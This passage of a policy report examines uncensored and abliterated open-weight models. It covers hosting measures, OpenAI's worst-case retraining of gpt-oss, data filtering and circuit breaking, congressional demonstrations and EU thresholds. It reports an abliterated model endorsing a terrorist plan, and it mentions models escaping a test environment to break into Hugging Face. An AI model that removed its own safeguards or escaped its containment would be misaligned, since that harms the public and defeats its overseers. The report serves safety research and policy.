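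Removal could also affect many harmless models. One of the three redistributors, a student developer, had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only 364 were uncensored. Suspending that account would remove more than 25,000 ordinary models to get rid of 4% of the uncensored copies. Deleting the 364 individually would avoid this, but someone would have to identify them correctly. About 30% of the repositories in 10a Labs' search results were false matches, so a host that deleted everything on such a list would remove thousands by mistake.

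Uploaders put "abliterated" or "uncensored" in a model's name so that people can find it. If hosts deleted models with those words in their names, many uploaders would choose other words, and moderators and researchers would find the models harder to track. Ordinary users would also find them harder to locate, so the ban might still reduce casual use.

Deleting abliterated models would not stop anyone with Heretic, a suitable computer and the developer's official release of a model from making another uncensored version. To prevent that, hosts would also have to remove the tools. WXXI News reported in May 2026 that Weidmann was working to keep Heretic publicly available if hosts took down abliterated models.

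### Labels, gates, ranking and scanning

Hugging Face lets uploaders mark a model "not for all audiences", which makes the site show a warning. Users can "click through this message", according to Hugging Face documentation quoted in ConductAtlas' *Not-For-All-Audiences Content Tagging*. The label can spare people violent or sexual material they did not want to see, but it will hardly deter someone who searched for an uncensored model. People can also install a model through Ollama's catalogue without ever seeing the warning on Hugging Face.

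Malware scanning protects the person who downloads a model. Hugging Face scans for malicious code with the security company Protect AI, according to Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner. This matters to users of uncensored models, who often have to trust strangers' files. But the scans look for malicious code in the files, so they would not flag an abliterated model just because it can help someone write malware. Scanning can also fail. The two malicious repositories labelled uncensored in November had been on the site for about two weeks when Hugging Face removed them.

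A host can gate access to a model by requiring users to log in, which deters some casual users and gives the host a record of who requested the model. Hugging Face tried this with GPT-4chan, and GitHub prefers a login requirement to deletion when it restricts dual-use code. Redistributors' copies may not have a gate, so the host would have to gate those as well.

Deciding which models to gate is also difficult. According to WXXI News, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says hosts can limit access to models specifically trained for "harmful purposes". A model trained to write scams fits that description better than an abliterated general-purpose model, whose producer may have wanted it to write crime fiction.

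Unranking models in search may be the most promising of the milder measures. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face may unrank Content* (2026) lists "Unranking the Content" among the actions the company can take. An unranked model would stay available to anyone with its address, including researchers, but fewer people would come across it while browsing. Unranking a model by mistake would also do less damage than deleting it by mistake, because the files would remain.

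Heretic grew rapidly while it was on GitHub's trending list, which is indirect evidence that visibility matters, though it may have been listed because it was already growing. Lower ranking would have less effect on programmers who install Dolphin through Ollama or users who follow a link from Reddit.

Hugging Face could test whether search ranking affects downloads by lowering the ranking of a random half of the repositories labelled uncensored and comparing the two halves' downloads over the next month. It would need to assign all copies of a model to the same half, because people might otherwise download a copy that still ranked highly. It would also have to count downloads per user, because automated programs download models without browsing search results.

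## What model developers and lawmakers have done

According to The Irish Times, Google responded to the *Financial Times* report of May 2026 by calling abliteration "a known technical challenge facing all open models" and saying that its own open models go through rigorous safety evaluations before launch. Meta declined to comment, but a person close to the company said it assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it can reduce the risk sufficiently.

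Neither company promised to make refusals harder to remove. Google also did not say whether its evaluations cover Gemma models with their refusals removed, although such versions appear soon after each release.

Neither reply mentioned enforcing a licence. A developer can attach conditions to its weights, and those conditions might help it against a company that sells an altered model. They are much less useful against an anonymous Hugging Face account whose owner could be in any country. Lin and colleagues found that nearly half of the web applications they studied broke a model's licence by using the model commercially, which suggests that many people expect no consequences.

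### Testing a model as if its refusals were gone

Before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss, it tried to find out what an attacker could do with the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI describe the test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They point out that developers had usually measured how often an open model refuses unsafe requests, which covers only the version the developer releases.

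OpenAI researchers retrained the larger gpt-oss model until it refused almost nothing, and found that this need not lower its general ability. They also trained it to be as good as possible at biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of a million dollars or more, but without the ability to build a comparable model from scratch. Few people who upload uncensored models have such resources, so the test probably overstates what most of them could achieve in these two fields.

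OpenAI tested whether the retrained model would reach the level it calls "High", which in biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known biological threats. OpenAI reported that its internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field.

The effect of removing refusals depended heavily on the test. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the released model scored about zero because it always refused, while the retrained version beat the expert score of about 20%. In cybersecurity, the released model had never refused the test questions, and extra training brought little improvement. None of the models could complete an attack on a practice network without hints.

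The retrained model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3, a closed model below the High level, on one of the company's own biology tests and worse on the rest. It generally outperformed the open models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, usually by a small margin. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained those models in the same way, so the real difference may be smaller. They concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities already available.

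They acknowledge that comparing a new model only with existing ones can miss a gradual increase in risk. Suppose each new open model scores two points higher on a test of dangerous capabilities than the best one before it. No single release looks like a significant advance, but after ten releases the best open model scores 20 points higher. They therefore recommend assessing a model's absolute risk as well.

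The result also applies only to a model from August 2025. By then OpenAI was already taking the precaution of treating a closed product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. Open models trail closed ones by less than a year, according to the International AI Safety Report, so some may well have reached that level by the summer of 2026. A developer would need to repeat the test for each new model, and the result might not favour release again.

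The test also left out fraud, harassment and sexual material involving children. An altered model that is no use to a bioterrorist could still write convincing scam messages.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold dangerous material it has learned. Filtering that material out of the training data is meant to prevent the model from learning it, so that removing the model's refusals reveals less.

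In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several models from scratch. The models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and each learned from about 550 billion tokens of text. They differed mainly in what the researchers had filtered out of that text. The strictest filter dropped every document containing at least two terms from a list associated with biological threats, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. A milder version ran some of the suspect documents through a small AI classifier and restored those it judged harmless.

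To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used multiple-choice questions on biology that might be relevant to weapons. A model could score 46% on the original test by always choosing the longest of the four answers, compared with 25% by guessing at random. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side.

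On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and lost no measurable ability in unrelated subjects. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training. Even after being retrained on about 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models still knew much less than the unfiltered model. They resisted this retraining more than ten times longer than models protected by the best existing methods.

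O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not a large amount of retraining in absolute terms. Someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They argue that good material would be harder to get than computing power, since the text and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to produce. They do not know how much material an attacker would need.

None of the researchers' defences, alone or combined, withstood every attack. Filtered models could also use dangerous information that appeared in the prompt, for example from a web search. The researchers note that a person who can find the right document could read it themselves, so the model may add little. It may add more for a novice who does not understand the document.

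OpenAI got less encouraging results from filtering. It filtered hazardous material out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology collections. Wallace and colleagues wrote that filtering "did not lead to easy wins". They compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology text had not been reduced in this way, and found that gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict.

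The two results are compatible because a model that reads half of the text on a subject can still learn most of the facts, since important facts appear in many documents. O'Brien and colleagues removed far more of the relevant text and compared models that were otherwise nearly identical, so their study is the better test of whether filtering can work. But their models were much smaller than gpt-oss-120b and not competitive even for their size. A larger model might work out some of the missing facts from ordinary biology.

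Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago raised a different doubt in the *Financial Times* report. He said a model without dangerous knowledge might be too "naive" to notice that someone was using it maliciously.

Filtering also does little about a model's willingness to help. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two other 2025 studies in which models trained without toxic or harmful text sometimes resisted misuse less well than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small number of documents, whereas a habit such as being rude or agreeing to a harmful request can develop without any particular document. If so, filtering could keep an abliterated model from being much help with a biological weapon, but it would not stop the model from writing threats or explicit role-play, which need no rare knowledge.

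In May 2026, WXXI News still described the research on filtering as early. The results are promising for a few narrow subjects where developers can identify the dangerous text and losing some legitimate biology is acceptable.

### Training a model to resist tampering

Developers can also try to make a finished model's safety behaviour harder to remove. One method, circuit breaking, trains the model so that harmful text disrupts its internal processing. The model should then produce poor answers on dangerous subjects, even if it no longer refuses to discuss them.

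O'Brien and colleagues compared circuit breaking with filtering and found that the two worked about equally well before any tampering. Circuit breaking was better at stopping a model from using dangerous information in its prompt, which filtering could not do. But researchers have repeatedly undone protections like circuit breaking with a few hundred steps of retraining or fewer, and sometimes harmless retraining was enough.

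They suggest that training added at the end changes how a model uses its knowledge but doesn't remove the knowledge. That would explain why filtering lasted longer, and why the combination beat either method alone against several attacks.

The researchers also tried teaching the model false biology, hoping that wrong facts would interfere with right ones. This failed, and the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text which merely sounded like biology helped the models guess the answers. An earlier experiment at Anthropic had made the idea look promising, so the failure is a reason not to rely on a defence that has worked only once.

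These experiments measured whether models recovered dangerous knowledge, not whether they kept refusing requests. A method that completely stopped a model from recovering dangerous biological knowledge could still leave its ordinary refusals as easy to remove as before. People who download an abliterated model for fiction or coding might not notice that such a method had been used.

### Withholding the weights

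A developer can prevent outsiders from editing a model's weights by keeping them private. For a model much more dangerous than anything already public, this is the most reliable of the four options. But it greatly hinders researchers, who need the weights to study how refusals work inside a model. O'Brien and colleagues published their models so that others could examine the effects of filtering.

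It can also drive customers away from the developer. In April 2026 the chairmen of two US House committees wrote that Chinese models' reported share of global AI workloads had risen from about 1% in late 2024 to about 30% a year later (House Homeland Security Committee, *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks*, 2026). The chairmen were making a case against Chinese models and called both figures estimates. One of their examples was Airbnb, which had said it used Alibaba's Qwen because it was "fast and cheap".

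If Google stopped publishing Gemma, many of its users would probably switch to Qwen or another open model. So would people who make uncensored models, who already use Chinese releases about as often as Western ones. Withholding a model therefore reduces the risk much less when a similar one is already available than when the model is clearly the best in a dangerous field.

Even then, the benefit may be temporary. If open models catch up within a year, withholding a model gives defenders up to a year to find and repair weaknesses in their software. That could be valuable in cybersecurity, because attackers can't exploit a flaw once it is repaired. It is less clear what a year's delay would achieve against fraud.

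### Demonstrations for the US Congress

On 22 April 2026, NCITE, the counterterrorism research centre, showed members of the House uncensored American and foreign models at a closed-door briefing. According to *Politico*'s account, reprinted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of ‘Jailbroken’ AI* (2026), the organisers hid the models' names.

NCITE's researchers had asked an ordinary model and an abliterated one to plan an attack on celebrations in Washington that summer. The ordinary model refused, and the abliterated one gave step-by-step instructions. Andrew Garbarino, the committee's Republican chair, asked a model how to kidnap a member of Congress and said it answered within three seconds.

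The briefing showed members that such models exist and will discuss terrorism, but not whether the advice was any good.

Andy Ogles, a Republican from Tennessee who chairs the cybersecurity subcommittee, said that some of this software was readily available on "kind of the black market". The copy of NPR's report on the website of WNYC, a New York radio station, adds that Hugging Face and GitHub are not black markets. The mistake could matter for policy, because lawmakers trying to shut down a hidden trade would look for anonymous sellers, but most of these models can be downloaded free from well-known American websites.

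NCITE returned on 1 September with six researchers, eight students and seven laptop stations. According to NCITE (2026), a congressional aide got a plan for a terrorist attack from a chatbot and asked whether to go ahead, and it replied, "Yes, you should." This exchange supports the concern of NCITE's Samuel Hunter that these models may encourage people, but it is a single example chosen for a press release.

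Don Bacon, a Republican whose Nebraska district includes NCITE's headquarters, did not know about abliterated models before the event. Pedro Allende, an under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, which funds NCITE, said that a written briefing could not replace typing a request and seeing the answer. A demonstration probably does affect politicians more than a briefing, but it can also make a danger seem better established than it is. NCITE told visitors that abliterated models have "no guardrails", but tests have found that many models sold or shared as uncensored still refuse some requests.

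### Investigations and bills

A week after the April briefing, Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, opened an investigation of Chinese AI models. They were mainly concerned about Chinese companies training cheap models on the answers of leading American ones. They argued that models trained this way may gain the American models' abilities without their safeguards. They sent letters to Airbnb and to Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, but not to anyone who removes refusals from models.

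In June, witnesses at a hearing on AI and cybersecurity warned that AI had made sophisticated attacks easier, according to a summary by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). They also called for better basic security in state and local government. That would help against attackers using any model, including a closed one they had tricked into helping.

On 23 July Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reported that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The sponsors were responding largely to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face.

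The bill would cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop, at companies earning at least $500 million a year from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI’s Recent Cyber Incident Has House Lawmakers Eyeing An ‘AI Kill Switch’*. Ignoring an emergency order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A hobbyist who abliterates Gemma at home would fall far below both thresholds.

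The bill could still affect open models indirectly, because a company cannot switch off copies that other people have downloaded. If the final law required a working shutdown for every covered model, a large company might decide that publishing the weights was too risky. The effect would depend largely on whether the duty ended once a copy left the company's control.

In September, ten representatives from both parties asked House leaders to take up AI legislation immediately. FedScoop's *Bipartisan coalition calls on House leaders to advance AI guardrails* reported that their letter cited recent incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and dozens of existing bipartisan bills. The House was about to recess through the midterm elections, and President Trump had just called fears about AI a "hoax". The demonstrations had raised awareness of uncensored models, but the lawmakers' most urgent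 proposals were about large companies losing control of their own systems.

### When the EU treats a modifier as a provider

The European Union's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model, usually the company that developed it. Someone who alters a model can also become a provider. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when this happens, because the Act does not.

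Under the guidelines, a modifier becomes a provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers posed by the most advanced models. The Commission treats a change as likely to be significant if it took more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. It measures computing in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

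| What the modifier can find out | Computing needed to become a provider |
|---|---|
| The original's training compute is known or can be estimated | More than a third of that amount |
| Unknown, and the original has systemic risk | More than a third of 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Unknown, and the original does not have systemic risk | More than a third of 10²³ FLOP |

For many language models, the Commission estimates training compute as:

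C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here P is the number of weights and D the number of tokens in the training text. Retraining the model on d tokens takes about 6 × P × d operations, which exceeds a third of the original compute only if d is greater than D/3, whatever the model's size. The models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on 550 billion tokens, so a modifier would need to retrain one on more than 183 billion to exceed a third. The longest attack in the paper used about 305 million, or about 1/600 of that.

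Abliteration falls much further short because it edits the weights without retraining. The *Financial Times* altered Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes on ordinary hardware. Suppose, generously, that it had used one Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, at half its peak speed for the full ten minutes. The guidelines put that chip's peak at 989 trillion operations a second, so the total would be:

C = 1 chip × 600 seconds × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

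The lowest fallback threshold is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, more than 100,000 times the computing used in Heretic's ten-minute run. Some of that computing might not count, because the Commission lets those who modify the most advanced models leave out computing spent on evaluation, and Heretic has to keep testing whether its changes are working.

The guidelines measure a change by the computing power used to make it, on the assumption that big changes need a lot. That assumption is reasonable for teaching a model new skills but not for removing safety behaviour, because a very small edit can change how a model responds to thousands of dangerous requests.

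When the Commission calculates the compute behind a model with systemic risk, it includes the compute used to train every model that was merged into it. If it applied the same rule to those who modify models, someone who merged two very large models in a few minutes might exceed the threshold, while someone who removed all the refusals from one of them would not.

The one-third figure is only indicative, so the European Commission could argue that removing a very advanced model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances" and ties this to the one-third threshold, so a producer could cite that page in their defence. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the EU's Court of Justice would make the final decision.

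A modifier who did become a provider would usually have limited duties, such as documenting the change and summarising any new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the modifier would also have to notify the Commission and assess and reduce the risks. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules with fines since 2 August 2026.

The guidelines leave more responsibility with the original developer. The Commission makes major modifiers responsible because the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what they will do. But developers can foresee abliteration, which Google itself calls a known challenge. A developer of an advanced open model would therefore struggle to justify a risk assessment that assumed the model's refusals would stay in place. Testing like OpenAI's is a sensible way to meet the duty to assess this risk, although the guidelines do not prescribe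 it.

EU law also gives some developers a reason not to forbid safety removal in their licences. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from several paperwork duties, but only if anyone may alter the model without restriction. The Commission does accept proportionate safety terms that limit dangerous uses, such as a ban on developing weapons. A ban on removing refusals would restrict alteration itself, so a developer that imposed one could lose the exemption. The most advanced models do not qualify for the exemption, so their developers would have less reason to avoid such a ban.

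### Objections to banning the tools

None of these American proposals would ban programs such as Heretic or make it illegal to upload an abliterated model. Such a ban would be challenged on free-speech grounds. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption software, a federal appeals court ruled that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still regulate what code does, and courts have not settled whether a file of weights counts as speech. But a law that defined an illegal model by the text it would produce would look more like a restriction on content than a law against malware does.

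Open-source developers could object that a ban would also cover useful work. For testing, OpenAI made a version of gpt-oss that did not refuse requests. NCITE needed abliterated models to warn Congress about them, and O'Brien and colleagues had to attack their own models to find out whether the defences worked. The internal pattern that Arditi and colleagues found can also make a model refuse more, so even a ban that described the technique precisely could cover research on strengthening refusals.

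Lawmakers could exempt research and security testing from a ban, but they would have to decide who qualifies. If only companies, universities and the police qualified, independent programmers would lose access while powerful institutions kept it, as Weidmann had warned. If anyone could claim to be a researcher, the ban would do very little.

A law could avoid some of these problems by requiring companies that sell access to altered models to check customers' identities before helping them attack a computer system. That would address the weakest part of Abliteration.ai's service without making it a crime to edit a model file at home. But customers who did not want to identify themselves could still download a free model from Hugging Face.
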